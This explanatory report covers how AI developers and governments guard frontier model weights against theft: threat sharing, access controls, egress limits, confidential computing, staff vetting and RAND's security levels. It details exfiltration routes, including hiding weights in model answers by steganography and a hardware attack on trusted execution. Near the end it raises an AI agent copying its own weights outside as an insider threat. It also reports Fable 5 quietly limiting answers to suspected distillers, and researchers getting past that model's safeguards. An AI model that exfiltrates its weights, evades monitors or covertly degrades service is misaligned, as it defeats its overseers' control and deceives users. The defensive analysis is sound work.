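The law clearly covers attempts to break in and copy weights. Its coverage of distillation is less clear because it excludes actions that "solely" violate a consumer's terms of service. A distiller who uses stolen credit cards or API keys is clearly doing more than that, but one who pays with a real card and breaks only the rule against training rival models may not be. Businesses' API contracts may not count as consumer terms, in which case the exclusion wouldn't apply, but the uncertainty could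 still worry a cautious company lawyer.

This uncertainty seems to have limited what companies share. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can exchange information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that they shared little about distillation because they weren't sure what antitrust rules allowed. Its author thinks narrow sharing would probably be legal. He wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to say so, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress to write the protection into law. His organization had asked the two agencies for this guidance, so he is arguing for his own proposal, but the gap he describes is real.

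Congress has kept the law alive only through short extensions:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The law's original ten years ended |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress restored it until January 30, 2026 |
| February 3, 2026 | After a second short lapse, Trump signed an extension to September 30 |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it to December 11 |

The February extension also retroactively covered the earlier gaps. That helps companies that shared information during a lapse, but when they were deciding whether to share, companies couldn't have known the gap would later be covered.

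Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul as the main obstacle to a long renewal of the law. He chairs the committee responsible for the bill and wants changes to protect free speech. Industry groups told House leaders that the Treasury's clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, was "fundamentally at risk" without the law.

The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the law through 2035. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the bill would also require the government to be able to share indicators in real time and to offer technical help to companies that use them. The Senate's version had stalled for other reasons, including a dispute over military action involving Iran. As of early November, the law was in force but due to expire on December 11.

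### What is not a threat briefing

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave, rather than received, classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. According to A News, which cited Axios, the companies met the staff in separate sessions to explain their new models and what these could mean for the security of critical infrastructure. An aide said the discussions also touched on the distillation memo. Little else about the sessions is public, and the fact that they were classified doesn't show that anyone told the companies about a plot against their weights.

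Government testing of models also differs from threat briefing, because the tests are meant to find out what harm a model could do, whereas a briefing is about what someone might do to the developer. A model that does badly on a hacking test can still be worth stealing. Under the June 2 order, the NSA measures a model's hacking abilities with a classified test and decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

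The two can overlap, because officials who test a model may notice a weakness in how the developer protects it, and the order allows them to share their assessments with developers. The Congressional Research Service warns that testing could also make federal systems a target, because they would hold sensitive details about models. The order calls for protections against insiders and hackers while the government has access, but it leaves the details to the agencies.

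A developer may also hesitate to report its problems to a government that can restrict its products. The June 2 order says that nothing in its section on new models authorizes mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used other legal powers, so this didn't strictly conflict with the order, but a company lawyer could reasonably take it into account when deciding how much to tell the government.

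### The United Kingdom

Britain divides the work between computer security, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handles, and the security of people and buildings. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, so the people who write public advice work in the same organization as those who intercept foreign communications. In the United States, the NSA intercepts communications, while CISA and the FBI do much of the talking to companies. The British arrangement should save at least one handover between agencies, though officials still have to remove sources and methods from what they share.

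The NCSC published guidelines on developing AI systems securely in November 2023, jointly with CISA and agencies from many other countries. It also runs a free service called Early Warning, which notifies companies if the internet addresses or domain names they have registered with it appear in the NCSC's data on attacks. This is a small automated version of the direct warning described above, and a young AI company can use it without knowing anyone in government.

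The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the UK's domestic security service MI5, advises on hiring, insider threats and physical protection. With the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), it also publishes guidance for technology startups on matters such as foreign investors. MI5 itself investigates spies and can brief a company or a person directly. It sometimes makes a specific warning public. In November 2025, it sent members of Parliament an alert naming two LinkedIn profiles that it said were being used to recruit for Chinese intelligence.

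British and American officials also warn companies together. In October 2023 the heads of the domestic security services of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) made their first joint public appearance, at Stanford University, close to many of the companies they wanted to reach. They accused China of stealing technology on a huge scale and published advice for startups. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said that Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. A developer can learn from a general warning like this that the danger is real, but not whether its own staff are among the targets. MI5 could share that only in private, and the public guidance from the NCSC and the NPSA doesn't identify which AI companies have had such a conversation.

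### China

China's intelligence agencies also warn the public. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described six kinds of AI risk in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking abilities. Chen didn't claim that anyone had used either model against China.

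Chen also listed espionage and data leaks, but his first worry was that people would use AI to spread political rumors and threaten the party's hold on power. The article would give a Chinese developer little practical help in protecting its weights. Chen also criticized foreign "closed-source ecosystems", a month before the Commerce Ministry proposed licenses for exporting the strongest Chinese models. The two positions are compatible if Beijing wants access to other countries' technology and control over its own, but a Chinese company couldn't tell from them whether it should publish its next model.

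More specific messages seem to go to companies in private. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States because officials worried that the travelers might reveal confidential information or be arrested. If the report is right, this was similar to an FBI defensive briefing, but with a stronger instruction.

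By July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry had reportedly held talks with Alibaba and other developers about limiting foreign access to Chinese models. These were policy discussions, and it is unclear whether officials also told the companies anything about spies. The internet regulator reportedly questioned DeepSeek and Moonshot about their own conduct.

In China, a warning can easily become an order. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support intelligence work, and rules from 2021 let the state security authorities name companies that must take measures against espionage, such as training their staff. Chinese developers therefore have much less freedom to ignore a warning than American and British companies, which can usually choose not to act on one. A Chinese developer also has to assume that anything it tells the state security ministry about its weaknesses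 will be available to an agency that can later demand its cooperation.

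## What protections keep weights from being taken?

A company that learns of a planned theft still has to stop it with its own defenses. No single defense works against every attacker, so developers combine several. For instance, a hacker who gets in with a stolen password may still be unable to copy the weights because the network limits how fast data can leave. RAND groups such protections into five increasingly strict security levels, SL1 to SL5. Daily Sabah reports that two unnamed people told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3.

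Developers rarely describe their defenses in detail because the details could help attackers. Anthropic published more than most in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules called ASL-3. It said it had more than 100 security controls and named a few, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data.

### Fewer copies, and fewer people who can read them

A company can't guard copies of its weights that it doesn't know about. Copies accumulate during training because the training program regularly saves a snapshot of the weights, called a checkpoint, in case of a crash. Researchers then copy checkpoints to other machines for experiments, and backup software may copy those. An inventory lists every copy, its location, who is responsible for it and when to delete it. Software can then search the company's storage for large files that aren't in the inventory.

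This helps against a thief who looks for a forgotten copy on a badly guarded machine. It doesn't protect the copies on the list, and a company with many customers can't cut those to one or two. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says customers can use the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own platform, so some copies are presumably in data centers that other companies run.

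Under the rule of least privilege, each person and program gets only the access needed for the job. Many companies also make access temporary, so an engineer has to request it and loses it after a few hours. If 200 employees can read the weights at any time, there are 200 × 8,760, or about 1.75 million, person-hours a year in which a thief could open the file with a stolen account. If the company instead grants 20 four-hour requests a week, there are 4,160 person-hours a year, about 420 times fewer.

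An intruder already inside the network can wait until someone is granted access to the weights, then use that person's machine. Administrators of the access system may also be able to grant themselves any access they want. The program that responds to customers needs to read the weights constantly, so an attacker who takes it over can read them without anyone's approval.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI also used "information tenting", under which only employees cleared for a project may see its details or talk about it in shared offices. This mainly protects training methods, which can leak through conversation.

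### Hardware keys and second approvals

A hardware login key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps when logging in. It holds a secret number that never leaves the device. The website sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address of the site it is really connected to, and the key uses the secret number to sign both. Only the holder of the secret number can produce this digital signature, but anyone can check it. If a fake login page fools the employee, the signature covers the fake page's address, so the real site rejects it.

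In the summer of 2022, attackers texted links to fake login pages to employees of two American technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. Some Twilio employees entered their details, and the attackers got into the company's systems and reached customer data. Three Cloudflare employees also entered their passwords, but Cloudflare required hardware keys and reported that the attackers couldn't log in.

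The key protects only the login, and it doesn't stop insiders, who have their own keys. After login, the browser stores a small file that proves the user has logged in, and malicious software on the employee's computer can copy that file. An attacker can also phone the help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost a key and ask for a new one.

Two-person approval is meant partly to guard against insiders. When one employee asks to copy or open the weights, the system won't act until a second agrees. A spy service that has recruited one engineer then has to recruit another or have the first deceive a colleague, which is probably easier. Someone who approves forty routine requests a day may approve the next one without reading it, so the request should state how much data will move and where it will go, and the approver should come from another team.

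A rule requiring two people to approve access to the weights also has to cover software changes. Otherwise, a single engineer could add a few lines to the program that serves customers and make it send out the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 controls include two-person approval for access to the weights and stricter management of software changes.

### How staff can use a model without reading its weights

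Most employees need to use the model but don't need access to its weights. A narrow interface lets them send prompts or submit examples for further training, and returns only answers or test scores. The training runs on the protected machines, and the new version of the model stays there. An intruder who takes over an ordinary employee's laptop then has roughly the same access to the model as a customer.

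Researchers who study how a model works internally need more than this. They look at its activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. In a model of Kimi K3's dimensions, one token produces at least

93 layers × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 megabytes

so a researcher who saves the activations for a million tokens, about 750,000 words, ends up with 1.3 terabytes. That is nearly as much as the 1.4 terabytes of K3's weights, and a guard who watches only the amount of data would struggle to tell the two apart. The company can make researchers do the analysis on the protected machines and take out only the results. This works well for standard experiments and badly for new ones, which often need code that nobody has reviewed. An interface that lets people run any program next to the weights is no longer narrow.

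Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models through the public API, showing that even a narrow interface can expose more than its designers intended.

### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It relies on the file being large. The time needed to copy the file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection, and 1.4 terabytes is 1.12 × 10¹³ bits. The middle column of the table shows the copying time at three speeds, and the last column shows it for smaller versions that a thief might be able to make.

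| Cap on outgoing data | Time for 1.4 terabytes | Time for 56 to 350 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 3 hours | 7 to 47 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 13 days | 12 hours to 3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 130 days | 5 to 32 days |

At the lowest cap, a thief who starts on release day needs 130 days, or just over four months, to copy the weights. If open models trail closed ones by four months, an equally good model will be free to download before the thief finishes. The security team also has 130 days to notice the theft instead of an afternoon.

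The cap has to apply to all outgoing traffic combined. If 100 machines may each send 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls all of them can take the file in 31 hours. A network limit also can't stop someone from carrying out a drive. Copying the whole file to a fast portable drive that writes a gigabyte per second would take about 23 minutes.

Compression weakens the limit further. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. A thief can compress weights this far because, unlike ordinary users, they don't need the compressed model to run fast and can spend a lot of time and computing power unpacking it. If the same factors held for a model of K3's size, its 5.6 terabytes (at the usual two bytes per parameter) would shrink to between 56 and 350 gigabytes.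 Brown and colleagues also tested defenses and recommend a forensic watermark, a slight change to the weights that later helps to trace where a stolen copy came from. The watermark doesn't prevent theft, but it takes few resources and could help investigators decide which data center to search.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced egress limits, which restrict how fast data can leave its systems, and called them preliminary. The systems can block outbound traffic if the volume suggests that someone is copying weights. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief with deep access to its systems would find it very hard to finish copying the weights before anyone noticed. It didn't publish the speeds it allows.

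### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

One megabit per second is less than a video call uses. A training cluster may manage with that, but a service with millions of customers can't. Suppose that the service produces a trillion tokens a day. This is a plausible figure for a large developer, since OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute, though that probably included the text customers sent in. At about two bytes per token, the answers come to

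10¹² tokens × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes per day

or an average of 185 megabits per second. The weights would fit into 17 hours of this legitimate traffic. Any cap on the total that lets customers get their answers is therefore too high to stop a thief.

The developer can send customer traffic through a separate gateway and keep the strict cap on all other data leaving the serving machines. The gateway passes only text and can compare the amount sent to each account with what the account paid for. A single customer would need about 700 billion tokens to receive 1.4 terabytes as answers, which would cost $3.15 million at Qwen4-Max's price. But a thief can spread the traffic over thousands of accounts.

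A thief who controls the serving machine can also hide data in answers that look normal, a technique called steganography. When a model picks the next word, several choices are often about equally good, so the thief's program could pick "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice with a customer account could then read the digits from the answers.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to detect stolen weights hidden in a model's answers. A model usually uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens, and a program calculates those numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the developer fixes the seed in advance, the same prompt should nearly always produce the same answer, which leaves little room for the serving machine to hide data in it. A second machine, which the thief doesn't control,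 repeats the calculation and looks for tokens that differ from the expected ones. Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the checker has to allow small deviations.

They tested this on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, the method cut the amount of data a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of what was otherwise possible, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. If that carried over to the trillion-token service, the thief could send at most 10 gigabytes a day and would need 140 days to take the full file, or 6 to 35 days for the compressed versions. The method therefore slows theft a lot, though probably by less than the headline 200-fold figure suggests, and it depends on the second machine staying out of the thief's control.

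### Checks on suppliers and software

Machines that hold weights run a lot of code the developer didn't write, so the usual defense is to allow only programs on an approved list. Anthropic's ASL-3 controls do this on employees' computers. The company records each program's hash and its maker's digital signature, and the computer blocks anything that doesn't match. This keeps intruders from installing their own tools and employees from running programs sent by email.

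Allowing only approved programs to run can't stop an attack that enters through an approved program. In the SolarWinds breach, intruders got into the system SolarWinds used to build its software and added malicious code to an update before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, which had a valid signature.

A developer can lower this risk by waiting before installing updates, building open-source programs from code it has read, and giving each program as little access as possible. But reading all the code is impractical. In 2024, a volunteer who had helped develop XZ Utils, a small compression tool included in many Linux systems, for more than two years turned out to have hidden a back door in it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door because logins on his computer were taking half a second too long.

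Hardware needs similar checks, which are harder to carry out. A server arrives with firmware, the basic software inside its chips, and few buyers can inspect it. Buyers can require signed firmware, use suppliers they trust and compare machines with one another. A state that can tamper with the chips at the factory could get past all of these measures.

### Encryption in storage, in transit and in use

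Encryption scrambles the weights so that nobody can read them without a key. Companies commonly encrypt stored files using AES with a 256-bit key, so someone who steals a drive or finds a discarded one gets nothing useful. When weights move between data centers, the two machines agree on a temporary key and encrypt everything they send, which protects the weights from anyone tapping the cable.

When weights are encrypted, a thief goes after the key instead. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so limits on outbound data can't protect it. Developers can keep keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that controls which machines may use them. But a machine that runs the model has to decrypt the weights into its memory, and an intruder who has taken over that machine can usually read them there.

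Confidential computing is meant to close this last gap. It relies on processors and GPUs that keep data encrypted in memory or shield it from other software on the machine. The process usually works like this:

1. The chip calculates a hash of the software that has just started on it.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that its maker built in.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
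4. If both are right, the server sends the key for the weights over an encrypted connection.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area, where the data center's own administrators can't read them.

This would be especially useful to a developer that rents its computers, because it protects the weights from the cloud provider's staff and from a hacker who has taken over the provider's systems. It doesn't help if a flaw in the approved software leaks the weights.

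Someone with physical access may also be able to defeat confidential computing. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that used a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems and showed that an unprotected machine could use such keys to pass as a protected one, including in setups with Nvidia's GPUs. A dishonest technician at the data center could carry out this attack, though a hacker in another country couldn't, so confidential computing doesn't replace locks and cameras.

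### What the NSA's warning on encryption may mean

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They said recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, the NSA separately called the discoveries and progress in quantum computing a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA told operators of national security systems, such as those that hold classified data, to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

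The two statements caused some alarm. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) note that the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods that websites and software makers use widely, but didn't say anyone had broken or weakened them. The NSA even allows a larger version of RSA, an older method, as a stopgap. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

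It is also unclear which discoveries the agencies meant. On November 30 Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. The attack would need a quantum computer, and Anthropic said it has no practical consequences for today's systems. But the agencies referred to several companies, and the NSA still recommends the lattice-based standards.

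None of the agencies mentioned model weights, so any consequence for weights is an inference, and it depends on the kind of encryption. Stored weights should be the safest because they are encrypted with AES, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. According to MTSI's *The Current State of Encryption Capabilities 2026* (2026), the best known quantum method would reduce the work of guessing a 256-bit key from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2¹²⁸. At a billion billion steps per second, that would still take about ten trillion years. The stored file is at risk mainly if the company protects the AES key with a weaker method.

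Weights in transit are more exposed. Two machines that have never shared a secret usually agree on a key through public-key cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A spy service could record the weights on their way to a new data center and decrypt them once it has such a computer. But if that is five years away, the model will probably have been obsolete for four years by then. Customer conversations sent over the same cables may stay sensitive much longer, and so may a good training method.

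The biggest danger may be forged digital signatures, because many of the other protections depend on signatures. Login keys, software updates and confidential computing all use them to establish that a person, program or chip is genuine. Someone who learned to forge the common kinds could immediately get malicious code onto the machines that hold the weights, without recording anything in advance. Nobody has shown publicly that this is possible today. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists firmware signatures among the NSA's priorities, because some hardware can't be updated after purchase. The advice is for government systems, but a developer that buys servers to use for years has the same problem.

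CBS News also raises the possibility that someone could steal a new code-breaking method from the AI company that discovered it. If so, developers have to protect such findings as well as their weights and training methods.

### Vetting and monitoring staff

Employees have to work with the model, so the company must decide whom to trust. Vetting starts with whether applicants are who they claim to be. An employer can check identity documents in person, call former employers at numbers it has found itself, and confirm that the person who turns up for work is the one it interviewed. These checks catch many impostors, like those Anthropic described to investors. They are much less effective against an engineer with a genuine identity and career who has agreed to help a foreign intelligence service, and they can't predict who will come under pressure later.

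The companies have therefore hired people who know how spies recruit. Constantin relays a Financial Times report from November 2026 that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. The newspaper relied on one unnamed person familiar with each company's plans. Other appointments are public. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025 whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

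These people probably also make it easier for the government to brief the companies, since they know whom to call and some may still have clearances. Their appointments are not evidence of how good the vetting is. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk, but it gave no results that outsiders could check.

Monitoring software records what employees open, copy and send, and alerts the security team to anything unusual, such as a large download shortly before someone resigns. Linwei Ding avoided such alerts at Google for about a year. According to his indictment, he copied text from company files into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which hid the text's source. Weights are far too large to copy that way, so monitoring is likely to be better at detecting theft of weights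 than theft of methods.

Researchers who feel watched by their employer may leave for a competitor. US law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, so a developer that avoided hiring foreigners would risk lawsuits. It would also lose much of the available talent.

### Offices and data centers

The Financial Times also described changes to the companies' buildings. OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps meeting rooms for visitors separate from its private ones, with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. A year earlier, the newspaper had reported that OpenAI used fingerprint scans for some rooms and kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection.

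Turnstiles keep out strangers and curious colleagues, but they check only a badge, which someone else can carry, as the intern did for Ding. Fingerprint checks fix that weakness. Neither helps when the person is allowed to be there. Alfozan worked at OpenAI when he allegedly hid his recorder there, and AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that several former employees weren't surprised to hear about the device. A company can search its rooms for hidden devices, as Anthropic said in 2025 that it would, but a search finds only devices that are there on that day.

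Most copies of the weights are in data centers, not offices. The main tasks there are controlling who can touch the machines, blocking the ports where someone could plug in a drive, and destroying old drives before they leave the building. Cameras and two-person rules for server rooms make it harder for a single technician to attach a device. If the developer rents the space, it has to rely on the landlord's guards and whatever inspections the contract allows.

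### Control over customers

Checking customers' identities is a defense against distillation and misuse. It does little against a thief who breaks into the servers, because customers never receive the weights. The basic check is a phone number and a payment card, both of which are easy to buy or steal. Since 2025 OpenAI has also asked organizations for a government-issued ID before they can use some of its models through the API, and one ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. That makes a network of 20,000 false accounts much more expensive, but it doesn't stop an operator who pays real people to lend their IDs.

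A developer can also limit its strongest model to customers it has vetted individually. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) says about 200 organizations have access to Anthropic's Mythos models, all in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing software flaws. With so few customers, the company can monitor what each one does, but each organization has to control its own employees and passwords. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* mentions reports that unauthorized people had gained access to restricted models but doesn't say how.

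Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around those safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This creates another store of sensitive data to protect. At first, Fable 5 also limited its answers to users whom Anthropic suspected of trying to copy it, without telling them. Anthropic apologized on June 11, 2026, after this became known. Three months later, the US agencies' advisory on distillation recommended much the same tactic.

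The day after the apology, Anthropic received the export directive. In response, the company switched off both models for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. The order took effect immediately, covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and included no explanation of the security concern. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Nationality is hard to check because the data a service normally collects doesn't show it. An internet address suggests where a user is, and a card shows which country the bank is in, but an Indian engineer in Texas looks the same as an American colleague. The API makes this harder, since thousands of employees may share one company's key. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that internal tools and AI agents also pass requests along automatically.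 Even if Anthropic had checked the passport of whoever opened the account, it wouldn't have known who was sending the requests.

According to Anthropic, the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. The order had nothing to do with stolen weights. In its own test, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. The company had a strong interest in that result, but it named the models, including one from another American developer and one from China. It then trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests.

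The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Before then, some websites had reported that Fable 5 was already back with nationality checks, but Tech Jack Solutions (2026) withdrew that claim on June 22 because it couldn't substantiate it. Anthropic mentioned no such checks when it restored the model, so a similar order might well force it to cut off access for all its customers again.

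## How strong must protection be, and how strong is it now?

A developer can adopt most of these protections and still lose its weights because it left one out. RAND therefore defines its security levels by the attackers a system can probably stop. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders. For each level, RAND also lists the measures it thinks a system needs at a minimum. It offers these lists as a rough guide, not as a complete standard or a test of compliance.

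| Level | Whom it should stop | Typical additions at this level | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and mass attacks with no particular target | Access control, a second login factor, regular updates | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, a watch on all copies, outside security reviews | Not specified |
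| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat program | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, trial thefts of the weights | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers | 8 |

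Each security level includes all the defenses of the levels below it. RAND assigns a defense to the lowest level at which attackers would have more than a minimal chance of succeeding without it. For example, occasional tests of employees' integrity start at SL4 because a state could get a spy hired, but few criminal gangs could.

The last column counts independent layers, meaning that an attacker who gets through one has gained nothing against the next. Suppose that an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting through any one layer. The chance of getting through all of them is then

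- SL3: 0.3² = 9 percent
- SL4: 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8 percent
- SL5: 0.3⁸ ≈ 0.007 percent

Real layers are rarely this independent. If one administrator's account can switch off all eight, a thief only needs to steal that account to get past them, and a ninth layer that the account could also switch off wouldn't help.

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, and others called such a cut unnecessary or impossible. They also disagreed about whether limiting outgoing data is worth the trouble. Most specialists would therefore understand roughly the same thing by a claim that a company has reached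 SL2, which isn't true of SL4.

RAND warns that cost and effort rise steeply from one level to the next and that some of the work for SL5 could take years. It generally advises companies to finish one level before spending much on the next. A company that has to move up several levels within a few years should start the slowest work for the higher levels early.

### Why SL5 was out of reach

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. It said that no combination of products on the market could protect a system with an internet connection from a determined and capable state. RAND would allow weights outside the isolated network only for production use, which includes answering customers. For that purpose it recommended developing a device, similar to the tamper-resistant boxes that hold encryption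 keys, that would run the model without releasing the weights.

Sella Nevo, that study's lead author, later explained in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* what the government would have to contribute. He says US agencies have technology that protects hardware from tampering and stops it from leaking signals, but have kept some of it to themselves. Checking employees as thoroughly as the government checks its own may require changes to employment law, and Nevo cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. A data center that could run frontier models at full scale and protect them from the strongest states would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes that the government own it and start with small pilot sites that only run models, since training takes far more machines.

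A company as large as Anthropic could pay for some of this itself, but it can't buy the classified technology or check job applicants against an intelligence agency's files. Nevo also argues that companies have too little reason to spend enough, because most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people and because a company that slows down for security may fall behind one that doesn't.

### A draft standard for SL5

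*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, sets out what the highest level would require in practice. The task force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This first version, from March 2026, covers the parts that take longest, such as buildings and hardware. OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

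The draft starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. The network contains smaller zones called weight enclaves, each at a single site, and only machines in an enclave may read the weights. These machines run as little software as possible, and every program must be tested and digitally signed before it runs. A physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to keep the weights inside the enclave even if every other protection fails. Anything too large for the limit leaves on encrypted drives.

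Most of the other requirements come from the way governments guard secrets. The buildings follow parts of the US rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence, with double-door entrances that let people through one at a time, and with shielding against stray signals. Data sent between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it. Staff fall into five tiers. Those in the highest tier go through interviews, as do their references, and accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. Only they may enter the protected areas without an escort, but even they may not enter alone.

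This network is intended for a company whose AI does most of its research, and which earns more from using the model internally than from customers. A public service like Claude or ChatGPT couldn't run on it because the users are outside the network. A developer could keep its newest research model at SL5 and sell a weaker one under ordinary protection.

Even this use puts pressure on the data limit, because the AI researchers run their experiments outside the enclaves, while the model that does their thinking is inside. Suppose that 1,000 AI agents each receive 50 tokens per second from the enclave. At two bytes per token, that makes

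1,000 × 50 × 2 bytes = 100 kilobytes per second

A limit that allowed this traffic would let weights the size of Kimi K3's (1.4 terabytes) leave the enclave in 162 days. A copy compressed to 56 gigabytes, the most extreme case in the earlier example, would take six and a half days. The thief would still have to get the copy out of the isolated network, but the limit alone wouldn't protect the weights for long.

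The limit also makes it hard to train one model at several sites. Training programs normally combine results from all the machines after every small batch of examples, often within seconds. Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative option, exchanging these results once a day on storage drives. They also ask whether any long-distance link is safe from a state, whether a private company can vet staff well enough, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious examples hidden in training data.

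Suitable chips are also lacking. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor to protect data in memory, and commercial chipmakers don't design their products to resist physical attacks. Designing a chip takes years, so a developer that wants something better in 2029 has to ask for it now. Even that may be too late for the models that most need SL5, since OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, according to the draft.

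### What the levels leave out

RAND designed its security levels to protect model weights. A company can secure its weights and still expose its training methods by letting staff discuss them freely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore propose a separate scale of five "insight security levels" for methods, based on 44 routes of attack, compared with RAND's 38. A company could be fairly high on one scale and low on the other. Thiergart and colleagues include methods among the things SL5 must protect, so their SL5 is broader than RAND's.

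The levels include some protection against distillation. At SL3, RAND calls for the developer to limit how many answers one set of login details can get. This would do little against a distiller with many accounts. If Alibaba had spread all of its roughly 1.6 million daily exchanges across 5,000 accounts, each account would have averaged about 320 a day. A cap low enough to prevent that would also block a busy programmer.

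AI agents that misbehave without an outside attacker are also missing. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an agent as a distinct kind of insider threat that might copy its own weights to an outside computer. They expect most of the defenses against states to work against it too, but leave specific measures to a later version.

The levels also don't measure whether a control works in daily use. An auditor can confirm that a company has a rule requiring two people to approve access to the weights without finding out whether the second person reads the requests.

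### The reported state of Anthropic and OpenAI

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. The Financial Times also referred to security assessments, but it is unclear who made them or how. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

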